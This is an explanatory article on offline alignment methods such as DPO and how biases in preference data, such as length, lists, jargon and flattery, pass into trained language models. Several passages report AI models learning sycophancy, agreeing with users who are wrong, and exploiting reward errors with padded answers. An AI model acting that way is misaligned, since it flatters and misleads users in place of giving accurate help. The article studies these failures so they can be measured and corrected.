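# Offline alignment of language models that is robust to dataset bias

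## What is offline alignment, and when is its data biased?

Offline alignment trains a language model to match human preferences, using a dataset fixed before training starts. Most such datasets consist of preference pairs, each with a prompt and two responses, one marked chosen and the other rejected. The labels come from human annotators or other AI models. Training pushes the model towards the chosen response and away from the rejected one. If the labels depend on something besides quality, such as length, flattery or bullet points, the model learns that preference as well.

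*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) illustrates padding with two responses to the prompt "What are the health benefits of regular exercise?" One is "Regular exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles, and reduces stress." The other spends 41 words on the same three benefits, with phrases like "muscular fortification through resistance training". If an annotator picks the longer response, the dataset then contains a pair in which the longer answer won although it answers the question no better. One such pair does little harm, but many annotators may share this preference. When four AI judges compared summaries for *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026), the longer one won about 74% of decided pairs, though some of the longer summaries may also have been better.

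### From preference pairs to a training loss

The usual account of where the labels come from is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each response y to a prompt x a reward r(x, y), a number for how good the response is, and assumes that

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time. A reward gap of 1 gives the better one 73% of the votes, and a gap of 3 gives it 95%. So the model has room for disagreement and for slips. It has no room for a lean that annotators share. As Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, point out, it treats every comparison as a noisy but unbiased measurement of quality.

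The older way of using such labels has two stages. Developers first fit a reward model, a separate model that scores responses, to the preference pairs. They then use reinforcement learning to find the policy π (the language model seen as a probability distribution over responses) that does best on

average reward − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Here π_ref is the reference policy, the model before alignment. The KL divergence measures how far the new policy has moved from it, and β sets how strongly that distance is penalized. The reward model is accurate only for responses like those it was fitted on, and without the penalty the policy may drift away from such responses or collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

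Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed how to get to the same policy without a separate reward model and without reinforcement learning. Their method, DPO, rests on the fact that the objective above has an exact solution. Divide it by −β, and the task becomes minimising the average of log(π/π_ref) − r/β over the policy's own responses. That average equals KL(π ‖ π\*) − log Z(x), where

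π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

and Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Z(x) does not depend on π, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero when the two distributions are identical. The best policy is therefore π\*.

This solution shows why a small bias matters. Suppose the reference policy is equally likely to give the short and the padded exercise answer, and 73% of annotators pick the padded one. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that corresponds to a reward gap of 1. With β = 1, the optimal policy favours the padded answer by 2.7 to 1, the same odds as among the annotators. With β = 0.1, the default in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, the odds are about 22,000 to 1. Real training runs move towards this optimum but stop well short of it.

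Nobody can compute Z(x), since it is a sum over every possible response. The trick is to solve the equation for the reward instead:

r(x, y) = β log(π\*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x).

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the Z(x) terms cancel. (For the same reason, adding a constant to the reward of every response to a prompt changes neither the predicted votes nor the best policy.) Put the policy in training in place of π\*, ask that it make the recorded labels as probable as possible, and the result is the DPO loss for one pair:

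L = −log σ( β log(π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − β log(π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)) ),

with y_w the chosen response and y_l the rejected one. Training minimises the average over all pairs.

β log(π/π_ref) is the policy's implicit reward for a response. It is positive if the response has become more likely than it was under the reference policy, and negative if less likely. At the start of training, the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses are both zero, and the DPO loss is 0.693. If the policy then doubles the probability of the chosen response and halves that of the rejected one, at β = 0.1, the implicit rewards become +0.069 and −0.069 and the loss falls to 0.626. The calculation is the same whether annotators preferred the chosen response for its accuracy or its length. In a test with planted biases, Ferrara and colleagues found that DPO moved a policy from an even split to 96%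 on the attribute that annotators favoured.

The dataset can also affect the reference policy, which is the starting point for training. In the standard method, developers sample both responses from the reference policy and then collect labels. In practice they often reuse a public dataset whose responses came from another model. When that model is unavailable, Rafailov and colleagues recommend first training a reference policy on the chosen responses. If those responses are long, the reference policy will probably write long responses too, and the KL penalty then keeps the model close to a policy that already has the bias.

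### Other offline methods, and online training

Several other methods are closely related to DPO. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, noticed that if one response always wins, the Bradley-Terry model can fit this only with an infinite reward gap, and the KL penalty then has no effect at any strength. This is common because many pairs have only one label. Their alternative, IPO, uses a squared loss that pulls the gap between the two log ratios towards a fixed target of 1/(2τ), where τ plays the role of β. If two responses start out equally likely and τ = 1, the exact IPO solution gives the constant winner a probability of 62%, while DPO pushes it to 100%. KTO, from Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, learns from single responses marked desirable or undesirable instead of pairs. It compares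 each response's log ratio with a baseline, and the effect levels off far from that baseline. Other methods use a reward model again. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, use a squared loss to train the policy so that differences in its implicit reward match differences in a reward model's scores. The method in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) regresses on the score of one response at a time. None of these changes removes a bias by itself. With a bounded target, for example, the policy still moves towards longer answers when the data favours them, though only by a limited amount.

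In online training, the model keeps producing new responses, which are judged as training proceeds. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, varied how often the model that writes the responses is updated, from every training step (online) to never (offline). They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from Meta with DPO at several update frequencies, using the same reward model to rank the responses. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which an AI judge compares answers, the length-corrected win rate was 27% before training, 53% after offline training, 82% with updates every ten steps and 83% after online training.

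Despite this large gap, developers still train offline, mainly because it takes less compute. Offline training needs no text generation inside the training loop, and developers can compute any reward scores once, in advance. Fisch and colleagues name Llama 3 and OLMo among the larger projects that chose offline DPO. Online training also doesn't correct biased judgments. If the reward model favours long answers, generating fresh responses gives the policy more chances to find them. Online training does allow developers to get judgments on the model's new behaviour, whereas offline training is limited to the comparisons in the dataset.

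### Noise, bias and shift

Suppose we have 1,000 preference pairs, each with one response that is actually better. The better response is the longer one in half of the pairs, so length doesn't predict quality. If annotators mislabel 200 pairs, the effect depends on which pairs they mislabel.

| | Better response is longer (500 pairs) | Better response is shorter (500 pairs) | Pairs won by the longer response |
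|---|---|---|---|
| No errors | 500 right | 500 right | 500 |
| Label noise | 400 right, 100 wrong | 400 right, 100 wrong | 500 |
| Dataset bias | 500 right | 300 right, 200 wrong | 700 |

With label noise, labels flip at random regardless of what the responses contain, whereas with dataset bias, the label is systematically correlated with a spurious feature, a property that predicts the label but should not determine what the model does. The noisy and biased datasets are both 80% accurate, so counting errors alone could not distinguish them.

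Label noise and dataset bias behave differently as the data grows. Under label noise, the share of wins for the longer response differs from 50% only by chance, typically by a point or two with 1,000 pairs and by a tenth or two of a point with 100,000. Under dataset bias, it stays at 70% however many pairs the developers collect. Held-out pairs from the same annotators show the same 70%, so a model that has learned the bias scores well on them. A correction that assumes 20% of labels are wrong at random discounts wins by long and short responses equally, so it cannot remove the bias toward longer ones.

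Careful annotators can also produce biased data. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government platform for collecting votes on chatbot answers, attributes many length and style effects to tendencies in human judgment "rather than annotation errors". A second annotator will often catch a random slip, but one who shares the first annotator's taste for long answers will confirm the first one's choice. Annotators can also disagree without anyone making an error. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues define the probability of a preference as the chance that a randomly picked person holds it, and people can split 60 to 40 on a pair of answers because they want different things.

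The third problem, a shift between training and deployment, can do damage even when every label is right. Suppose the training prompts mostly ask for explanations, and the longer response is truly better in 700 of 1,000 pairs. A model that has learned only to prefer longer responses agrees with 70% of the labels. If it is then deployed to users who mostly want quick answers, and the longer response is better in only 300 of 1,000 cases, the same preference is right 30% of the time. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, call this policy misgeneralization: the policy has learned a stand-in for quality that worked on the training distribution. In their analysis, a shift does harm only when it goes in the opposite direction from what the model learned. If the new users had also wanted explanations, the model's reliance on length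 would have gone unnoticed.

Distribution shift can hurt even a model that doesn't rely on spurious features, for example when it is trained on English conversations but has to answer in Finnish. A model that relies on length is exposed to one additional kind of shift, and its developers may not know it.

### Deciding that a feature is spurious

These examples assumed we know which response is better. In a real dataset, a judge has to decide, and differences in length can make that hard. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) gave five AI judges two kinds of response pairs. In 50 pairs, one response was a padded version of the other, about 2.8 times as long with the same content, so the right verdict was a tie. Llama 3.3-70B favoured the padded version by a net 44 percentage points and Gemini 2.5 Pro by 40, while Claude Sonnet 4 slightly favoured the short one. In another 25 pairs, the shorter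 response was a cut-off copy of the longer one, and all five judges correctly picked the complete answer 88% to 100% of the time. A correction that removed all effect of length would risk removing this preference for complete answers along with the bias towards padding.

Moya and colleagues acknowledge that calling a feature spurious involves a choice. They call a feature spurious "by design" when it should not determine what the deployed policy does, even though it may well influence annotators. They formally assume that human preferences stay the same when a spurious feature changes and everything relevant to quality stays fixed. Taken literally, this is hard to reconcile with their own example of annotators who like longer answers at equal quality. It makes more sense as an assumption about what people would want on reflection than about the labels they actually give.

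Researchers also differ on what counts as bias. Bharadwaj and colleagues compare models with the majority vote of three people, so a model counts as biased only where it disagrees with that majority. The models they tested chose list-formatted responses 89.5% of the time, but the reward models among them disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of these pairs, because people mostly liked the lists too. The preference for lists is therefore a small bias by this measure. Soumik instead counts any preference for formatting as a bias when the content is the same, and this was the largest bias in the study. In a small check, two human annotators chose the formatted version 57% of the time, compared with 73% to 97% for four of the five judges. This suggests that most of the judges' preference goes beyond what readers want, although 30 pairs is weak evidence.

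The human standard cannot detect a bias that people share. If annotators favour answers signed with certain names, few developers would want the model to do the same. Ferrara and colleagues therefore treat the rate at which a model should show such an attribute as a normative decision that the labels do not settle. Milder cases also require such a decision. The padded exercise answer adds a suggestion to exercise for at least 30 minutes a day. This is no use to someone who asked only about benefits, but it might help someone planning a routine, and a developer has to decide which of them the model should serve.

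## Where do the biases in preference data come from?

A feature such as length can bias a preference dataset only if the two responses in a pair differ in that feature and the labels correlate with the difference. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates what a dataset can measure from what its annotators actually prefer. Bias can come from the models that write the responses, which determine how the responses differ, or from the people or AI judges who usually decide which one wins.

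### Human annotators

*The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) estimated how much people value length, using 128,317 votes from 2024 and 2025 on Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous chatbot answers. An AI judge scored each answer's accuracy from 0 to 10. At equal accuracy, an answer one standard deviation longer (roughly three times as long) won 60% of the time. That is a slightly larger effect than the last three points of accuracy had, since a fully accurate answer beat one that scored 7 in 57% of cases. Serious errors mattered more than length, with an answer that scored 7 beating one that scored 3 in 73% of cases. Some of the length effect may be a legitimate preference for completeness.

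Users disagree about style. By the same estimates, 9% prefer shorter answers, 46% dislike emoji and 42% would rather not have a table. The bias in a dataset therefore depends on who labels it, and some corrections estimate a separate bias for each annotator. Bias also varies by topic. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) found that length counted for more in conversations about controversial subjects. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), the preferred answers to clinical questions were systematically longer but tended to be rated less safe. In the dataset used in *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), by contrast, chosen responses are barely longer than rejected ones, averaging 956 characters against 940.

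Agreement with the user is harder to classify as a bias, because the user is often right. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, had an AI grader rate how far responses in three human preference datasets agreed with the user. In HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic, the preferred response was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 points. The gap was 8.6 points on Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries. The gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user made a correct factual claim. But when Arena users made moral or interpersonal claims that the grader considered invalid, the gap was 23.4 points, compared with −2.3 in Community Alignment. This may be partly because Arena users vote on replies to their own messages.

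A model may learn to agree with everyone even from appropriate agreement, if most users in its training data are right. *The State of HUMAINE*, a report by Prolific, a company that recruits people for online studies, describes a similar problem. People rewarded substance over flattery 2.5 to 1 in more than 100,000 comparisons, yet the report concludes that models still learn sycophancy from the pooled data.

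*compar:IA* suggests that some voters may not read both answers carefully and may rely on length, tone or formatting instead. It suggests they may also trust a faster answer more. Speed isn't visible in the text, but if the faster models share a style, a preference for speed will look like a preference for that style.

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, point to annotators' errors of reasoning as a source of bias. When people read about Linda, an outspoken philosophy graduate, most think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than to be a bank teller, which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. An annotator with this intuition may prefer an answer containing the same mistake. Horter and colleagues simulated their biased labels, so their experiments don't show how common this is in real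 datasets.

The labels can also favour a feature that annotators dislike. Bharadwaj and colleagues studied five features (length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness) in 2,500 pairs from Skywork, a preference dataset used for many open reward models. Responses formatted as a list won 65.5% of the time against responses that weren't, and responses with jargon won 54.4% of the time against responses without it. But when people compared two versions of the same answer, they chose the one with added jargon only 20.9% of the time. The researchers suggest that jargon may be more noticeable when it is the main difference between two answers. Another possibility is that jargon tends to accompany expertise in ordinary responses, and annotators were choosing the expertise.

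### AI judges and reward models

Those paired versions also show how far models' preferences differ from people's. For each feature, GPT-4o rewrote 100 answers to add it, then rewrote the results to remove it, so that both versions of an answer were rewrites. The human annotators, four reward models trained on Skywork data, and three general-purpose models acting as judges all compared the same pairs.

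The reward models chose the longer version 60.1% of the time, while people chose it 33.7% of the time. For jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%. Across all five features, the models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs, and for jargon and vagueness the reward models disagreed with it on more than half. The reward models chose flattering versions about as often as people did, but their choices differed from people's on about 41% of the pairs. The general-purpose judges chose flattering versions roughly 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Each human figure is based on only about 90 pairs, so it could easily be off by several points, but the gaps for length and jargon are much larger than that.

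On average, the presence of these features correlated at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's. If developers use such a reward model to label a new dataset, the new labels may be more biased than the data the reward model was trained on. A model may also pick up a bias from only a few examples. *From Lists to Emojis*, which found that preference models favour lists, links, bold text and emoji, reports that less than 1% of biased data was enough to inject a significant bias.

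Developers can also write a bias into the judge's instructions without meaning to. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading rubrics for values such as empathy and supportiveness, with no mention of sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". The researchers then trained a small Llama model with online reinforcement learning, using 20 such rubrics and 20 that prioritised the opposite of each value. The model agreed inappropriately with users in 39.9% of test cases under the first set and 36.9% under the second. The rate was higher under the first set for all 20 values. However, the researchers had picked values that were likely to produce this result, and 20 randomly chosen values had effects in both directions.

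Some judges prefer familiar writing. In *RewardBench 2* (2025), reward models scored answers from eight models to 977 prompts. Each reward model ranked answers from its own base model, or from a close relative, slightly higher than other reward models did. The general-purpose judges that Soumik tested showed no such uniform pattern, and they sometimes favoured answers from other model families. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) also describes preferences for specific details, such as numbers, and for answers that seem to have majority support.

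### The models that write the responses

A dataset can also become biased without a judge. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) proposed labeling pairs by model size, so that for every prompt a larger model writes the chosen response and a smaller model from the same family writes the rejected one. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to prefer the answers of a 3-billion-parameter model to those of a 1.5-billion-parameter one. The trained model matched Tülu 3, an open model whose developers used much larger models to write the answers and spent about $10,000 to have GPT-4o rate them.

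The two models differ in style as well as quality, and the differences tend to be consistent throughout the dataset. Training can respond strongly to such differences. In one experiment by Geng and colleagues, the chosen response always had three bold headings and the rejected one always had two. DPO increased the number of bold headings a small Llama model wrote per answer from 5.9 to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading.

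*Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues, 2026) calculates how well a difference in style predicts which response is chosen. A response either has or lacks a feature f, such as bullet points. The share of responses with f is p_chosen for the larger model, which writes the chosen responses, and p_rejected for the smaller model, which writes the rejected ones. A classifier then predicts which response in a pair is the chosen one, using only f. If only one response has f, the classifier picks that response. Otherwise it picks at random.

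Let a be the share of pairs in which only the chosen response has the feature, and b the share in which only the rejected one does. The classifier gets all of the first group right, all of the second group wrong, and half of the rest right:

accuracy = a + ½(1 − a − b) = ½ + ½(a − b).

Pairs in which both responses have the feature add equally to p_chosen and p_rejected, so a − b is the same as p_chosen − p_rejected. If the smaller model uses the feature more often, the classifier should pick the response without it, which turns the difference into an absolute value:

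accuracy = ½ + ½ |p_chosen − p_rejected|.

Suppose the larger model uses bullet points in 80% of its responses and the smaller one in 30%. If the models write independently, only the chosen response has bullet points in 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% of pairs, and only the rejected one does in 0.2 × 0.3 = 6%. In the other 38%, both responses have bullet points or neither does, so the classifier guesses and is right half the time. It is therefore right in 56% + 19% = 75% of pairs, without using any information about quality. Curci and colleagues assume independence in their proof, but the derivation above doesn't need it. Independence is often unrealistic because both models answer the same prompt, and a request for a list will usually produce two lists.

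A bias can cancel out across a dataset and still persist within each topic. Suppose half the prompts are about mathematics and half about coding. In mathematics, the larger model uses bullet points 80% of the time and the smaller one 30%, and in coding the rates are reversed. Both models then use them 55% of the time overall, so the formula gives 50%, the same as guessing. But a classifier that knows the topic is right 75% of the time in both halves. A language model reads the prompt, so it can learn to use bullet points for mathematics and avoid them for code. Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't remove this bias. The nearly equal average lengths in *Preference learning in shades of gray* could, in principle, hide a pattern of this kind.

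Curci and colleagues trained a classifier to tell chosen from rejected answers to school mathematics problems, using 11 formatting features such as bold text and answer markers, but not length. Its AUROC, the probability that a random chosen answer gets a higher score than a random rejected one, was 83% for a pair of OLMo 2 models from the Allen Institute for AI and 100% for a second pair, which they included as an extreme case. A check on length alone would have missed this formatting difference for the OLMo 2 models, because the larger model's answer was longer less than half the time. For a pair of Gemma 2 models from Google, the larger model's answer was longer 87% of the time.

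To test how such data affects training, the researchers took a dataset of responses from many models, ranked by an AI judge, and replaced the responses with those of a single pair of models. OLMo2-1B-SFT, a one-billion-parameter model with no prior preference training, gained an average of 4.80 points on four benchmarks when trained on the original data. With five single-pair datasets, the average change was −0.14 points, and the best pair gave only +0.67. Single-pair data also improved the models' accuracy at telling chosen from rejected responses by about 27%, without a matching improvement on benchmarks. This is what we'd expect if the models were learning style.

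The original data had both more generators and a judge, so we can't tell from this comparison which of them mattered. Curci and colleagues therefore built another dataset from nine models without a judge. They sorted the models into three tiers by benchmark score and, in each pair, took the chosen response from the model in the higher tier. The table gives the average change in points across seven benchmarks.

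| Model in training | Single pairs (average) | Nine generators, no judge | Original data, with judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B | +0.55 | +1.45 | +3.18 |
| Gemma2-2B | +0.82 | +2.00 | +3.83 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | +0.15 | +0.54 | +2.64 |
| Mistral-7B | +0.14 | +0.06 | +0.52 |

Averaged over the four models, the extra generators closed a little over a quarter of the gap between single pairs and the original data. But the whole benefit came from IFEval, a benchmark for following instructions. On the other six benchmarks, the nine-generator data did slightly worse than single pairs (+0.1 against +0.2 points). Even the improvement on IFEval may have come from chosen responses that were much better at following instructions, rather than from diversity. The researchers had used IFEval scores to form the tiers, and top-tier models scored 71% to 77% on it while bottom-tier models scored 16% to 47%.

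Adding more generators removes a bias only if the feature ends up equally common among chosen and rejected responses. In the nine-generator dataset, responses from top-tier models are never rejected and those from bottom-tier models are never chosen, so any feature that distinguishes strong models from weak ones remains a bias. Curci and colleagues acknowledge that if stronger models happen to write longer answers, pooling will not remove that association.

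It isn't clear why Geng and colleagues did so much better with a single pair. They trained a different model on different prompts, and either could matter. Curci and colleagues never altered the style features directly, so something other than style may have limited their models' performance. They also note that the developers of OLMo 3 used both size-based labels and an AI judge's labels, and found that the two complement each other.

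## Why does training absorb the bias?

When chosen and rejected responses differ in style, nothing in the DPO loss stops the policy from learning the difference. Moya and colleagues calculated how much of it the policy learns in a simplified model. Their calculation explains how a small but consistent bias gets into the policy, and why more data of the same kind doesn't remove it. To explain why trained models often write answers much longer than those in the dataset, we also have to look at what DPO does to responses that no annotator compared.

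### DPO as logistic regression

Suppose a few numerical features φ(x, y), such as quality and length, describe each response y to a prompt x. A log-linear policy has a weight for each feature, and the probability of a response is proportional to the exponential of the weighted sum of its features. Let w be the change in these weights since the start of training, so w = 0 for the reference policy. Let Δ be the chosen response's features minus the rejected one's.

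The policy's log ratio for a response is then w·φ(x, y), the sum of each feature times its change in weight, plus a constant that is the same for every response to the prompt. The constant cancels when DPO compares two responses, which leaves

L = −log σ(β w·Δ).

This is logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum.

Training moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. For one pair, that direction is

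β (1 − σ(β w·Δ)) Δ.

When training starts, w = 0 and σ(0) = ½, so the average push over the dataset is (β/2)μ, where μ is the average of Δ. If chosen responses are longer than rejected ones on average, the weight on length therefore rises from the first step.

The push weakens later, because the factor 1 − σ shrinks for pairs that the policy already ranks correctly. As long as the margins β w·Δ stay small, we can replace σ(z) with ½ + z/4. The average push becomes (β/2)μ − (β²/4)Σw, where Σ is the matrix of second moments, the average products of the feature differences. The weights stop changing when the two terms balance:

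Σw = (2/β)μ.

### How length gets its weight

Take two features, quality and length, and set β = 1. Scale both so that the average squared difference is 1. Suppose the chosen response is better by 0.10 and longer by 0.06 on average, and the product of the two differences averages 0.2, which means that better responses tend to be longer. The balance condition is then

w_quality + 0.2 w_length = 0.20
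0.2 w_quality + w_length = 0.12,

and the solution is w_quality ≈ 0.183 and w_length ≈ 0.083. The policy gives length a little under half as much weight as quality.

Now suppose chosen and rejected responses have the same average length, so the right-hand side of the second equation is zero. The weight on length becomes about −0.042, so the policy learns to prefer shorter responses even though comparing average lengths would show no bias in the dataset. Better responses tend to be longer here, so chosen responses would be slightly longer on average if quality alone decided the labels. Because they aren't, the fit includes a penalty on length.

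Moya and colleagues call these two channels mean spurious bias (chosen and rejected responses differ in the spurious feature on average) and correlation leakage (the spurious feature is correlated with quality). They prove that if either is present, the policy puts some weight on the spurious feature, unless the two effects cancel exactly.

The exception is more important than it sounds. In the example, the weight on length is

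w_length = 2(μ_length − 0.2 μ_quality) / 0.96,

which is zero when the chosen responses are longer by 0.02. To a close approximation, that is the difference we'd see if annotators followed the Bradley-Terry model and judged only by quality, since the better responses are also a bit longer. So a correlation between length and quality doesn't by itself bias a fully trained log-linear policy. What matters is whether chosen responses are longer or shorter than their quality would predict. With a difference of 0.06, the annotators favour length, and with a difference of zero they penalise it.

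This cancellation requires training to reach the optimum and the policy to be able to represent quality, and real training may not meet these conditions. With μ = (0.10, 0.02), the first step raises the weight on length by a fifth as much as the weight on quality. Only later steps remove the weight on length, so a run that stops early keeps some preference for length. If the policy could use only length, the balance condition would be w_length = 2 × 0.02 = 0.04, because length would be the best available proxy for quality. Length is often easier for a network to represent than factual accuracy.

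A stronger KL penalty doesn't help much either. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 divides both weights by ten, from 1.83 and 0.83 to 0.183 and 0.083, so their ratio stays the same. A higher β keeps the policy closer to the reference policy, but it shrinks the improvement in quality in the same proportion as the preference for length.

### Why more data doesn't help

Suppose the association with length reverses after deployment, so that the preferred response is shorter by 0.06 on average, while μ_quality and the second moments stay the same. The average margin was 0.183 × 0.10 + 0.083 × 0.06 ≈ 0.0233 on the training data. At deployment it falls by 43%, to 0.0183 − 0.0050 = 0.0133. A policy that used only quality would have a margin of 0.0200 in both cases.

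We can also compare policies by the average log-probability they assign to the correct label. For small margins, the gain over the untrained policy is half the average margin minus an eighth of the average squared margin. The table gives this gain in thousandths.

| Policy | Weight on quality | Weight on length | Gain in training | Gain at deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to the training data | 0.183 | 0.083 | 5.8 | 0.8 |
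| Fitted without using length | 0.200 | 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Fitted to the deployment data | 0.233 | −0.167 | −1.7 | 8.3 |

Using length adds 0.8 in training and costs 4.2 at deployment.

These figures assume unlimited training data. With a finite dataset, the fitted weights also contain random error, so Moya and colleagues split the total error at deployment into an estimation term and a shift term. The estimation term is the gap between the policy fitted to the finite dataset and the one fitted to unlimited data from the same source. Apart from a small contribution from regularization, their upper bound on this term falls roughly in proportion to 1/√n for n pairs, so 100 times as much data reduces the bound to about a tenth. The shift term is the gap between the policy fitted to unlimited training data and the best policy for deployment, which is 8.3 − 0.8 = 7.5 in the example. This term doesn't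 depend on n, and collecting more pairs from the same annotators only brings the weight on length closer to 0.083. To change that value, developers need different data, such as the ties that Moya and colleagues propose to add, or a different loss.

The shift term measures more than the harm from spurious features. The policy that fits the deployment labels best also relies on length, but in the opposite direction, so even a policy that ignored length would have a shift term of 3.3. Developers who want the model to ignore length should compare it with the policy that ignores length instead.

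The derivation assumes that margins are small and that the same features determine quality in every answer. Replacing σ(z) with ½ + z/4 gives an error below 0.02 for margins up to 1 and below 0.12 for margins up to 2, but well-trained policies can have larger margins. The second assumption is a simplification, since extra length is padding in one answer and necessary detail in another. The bound on the estimation term also requires that features and weights are bounded and that deployment data doesn't vary much in directions the training data barely covers.

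Moya and colleagues tested how much of this holds without the simplifications. In simulations with log-linear policies, the formula matched the learned weights when margins were small but needed higher-order corrections when they were larger. They then hid the features from the model by mixing them through a random nonlinear function, and trained a small neural network with DPO. Its accuracy was about 70 percentage points higher on pairs where the spurious features agreed with true quality than on pairs where they opposed it. When they reversed the correlation, accuracy was about 25%, well below chance, and more training data did not raise it.

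The researchers also trained a language model to choose between hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better, while features like building age and lobby size were only correlated with the better choice during training. The model chose correctly in 92% of cases when the correlation held, 74% when they removed it and 64% when they reversed it. The formula doesn't predict these numbers, but the pattern is the same. Because the researchers built the correlations into both experiments, the results show that networks will use such features, but not how much they do so with real preference data.

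### Optima outside the dataset

In the small-margin analysis, the weights converge to finite values, but with real preference data they may never converge, because the loss on a pair with only one label is minimized only as the reward gap goes to infinity. Fisch and colleagues worked out which policies are optimal under DPO in that case, and many of them are useless.

The DPO loss depends on the ratio between the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses, not on how likely either one is. Suppose the reference policy gives each response a probability of 10%. Policy A raises the chosen response to 90% and lowers the rejected one to 5%. Policy B lowers the chosen response to 0.1% and the rejected one to 0.0001%, and almost always writes something that isn't in the dataset. The chosen response is 18 times as likely as the rejected one under A and 1,000 times as likely under B. With β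 = 0.1, the loss is 0.56 for A and 0.41 for B, so B has the lower loss even though it almost never gives the response annotators chose.

Fisch and colleagues prove a general version for a policy that can adjust the probability of each response separately, trained on pairs that have no responses in common. The loss reaches its minimum in the limit where the policy gives every rejected response zero probability and every chosen response some probability, however small. The remaining probability can go to any other responses. β affects how fast training approaches such a policy, but not which policies are optimal. Real networks can't adjust each response separately, because changing the probability of one response also changes the probabilities of many similar ones, and developers stop training long before the limit. Fisch and colleagues argue that the simplified case is still closer to practice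 than it looks, since a policy may have billions of parameters and a dataset has far fewer pairs.

Fisch and colleagues also studied a bag-of-words model, which picks each word independently and ignores order, to see where the probability goes. Suppose the chosen response is "exercise strengthens the heart", the rejected one is "exercise strengthens the lungs", and the model's vocabulary contains only these five words. At first every four-word sequence has a probability of 1/625, or 0.16%. The words that both responses share cancel out of the gradient, so DPO only raises the score of "heart" and lowers that of "lungs". Once each score has moved by 3, the chosen response's probability has fallen to 0.007%, and the model writes "heart heart heart heart" 57% of the time. They show that, in general, probability moves towards sequences made up only of the words that most distinguish the chosen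 response from the rejected one. The chosen response loses probability faster when the two responses are more similar.

In a biased dataset, the part that doesn't cancel may be the spurious feature. If chosen responses reliably contain one more bold heading than rejected ones, while the content varies from pair to pair, training reinforces the extra heading most consistently. The runaway growth of bold headings in the experiment by Geng and colleagues looks like the same process, although a language model isn't a bag of words.

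In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) observed the loss of probability in training runs. The chosen responses in the dataset became less likely during training in all of their experiments, most of all in offline training. Infinite rewards can't be the only cause, because they used IPO, which aims for a finite gap between the two responses' log ratios. Like DPO, IPO constrains only that gap. The offline policies still improved on the starting model, so falling probabilities don't necessarily mean that training has failed.

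### Answers longer than those in the dataset

*Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Rafailov and colleagues, 2024) was the first study of how DPO affects length. They trained a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, small and old by today's standards, on two human preference datasets. Chosen responses were on average only 5% longer than rejected ones in HH-RLHF and 8% longer in a dataset of Reddit summaries. The trained models wrote answers about twice as long as those in the datasets, and lower values of β gave longer answers. On HH-RLHF, most of the increase came in the first tenth of one pass through the data, and the win rate, as judged by GPT-4, also peaked then.

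Park and colleagues then found that the implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on responses from the dataset, but that length explained 30% to 46% of its variance on the policy's own answers. They conclude that DPO shares a problem with reinforcement learning that uses a reward model, where the policy exploits errors in the reward on responses unlike the training data. A dataset of short summaries contains little information about whether a much longer one would be better. In a log-linear policy, a positive weight on length keeps applying as answers grow. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes this as a structural vulnerability of DPO-like objectives. It also cites an experiment in which a fixed DPO policy's answers became extremely long when the researchers searched more widely for high-probability answers. The same happened with a policy trained by reinforcement learning,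 so the weakness isn't unique to DPO.

The correlation between length and implicit reward on the policy's own answers is weaker evidence that DPO goes beyond its data than it seems. The implicit reward of an answer is β times the sum of a log ratio for each token (a word or part of a word). When the trained policy writes the answer, the average log ratio of each token is a KL divergence, which is never negative, so longer answers tend to have higher implicit rewards even if training gave the policy no preference for length. The doubling of answer length doesn't have this problem, so it is better evidence. Because of this doubling, developers can't rely on held-out pairs to detect the bias and need to measure the answers that the model writes.

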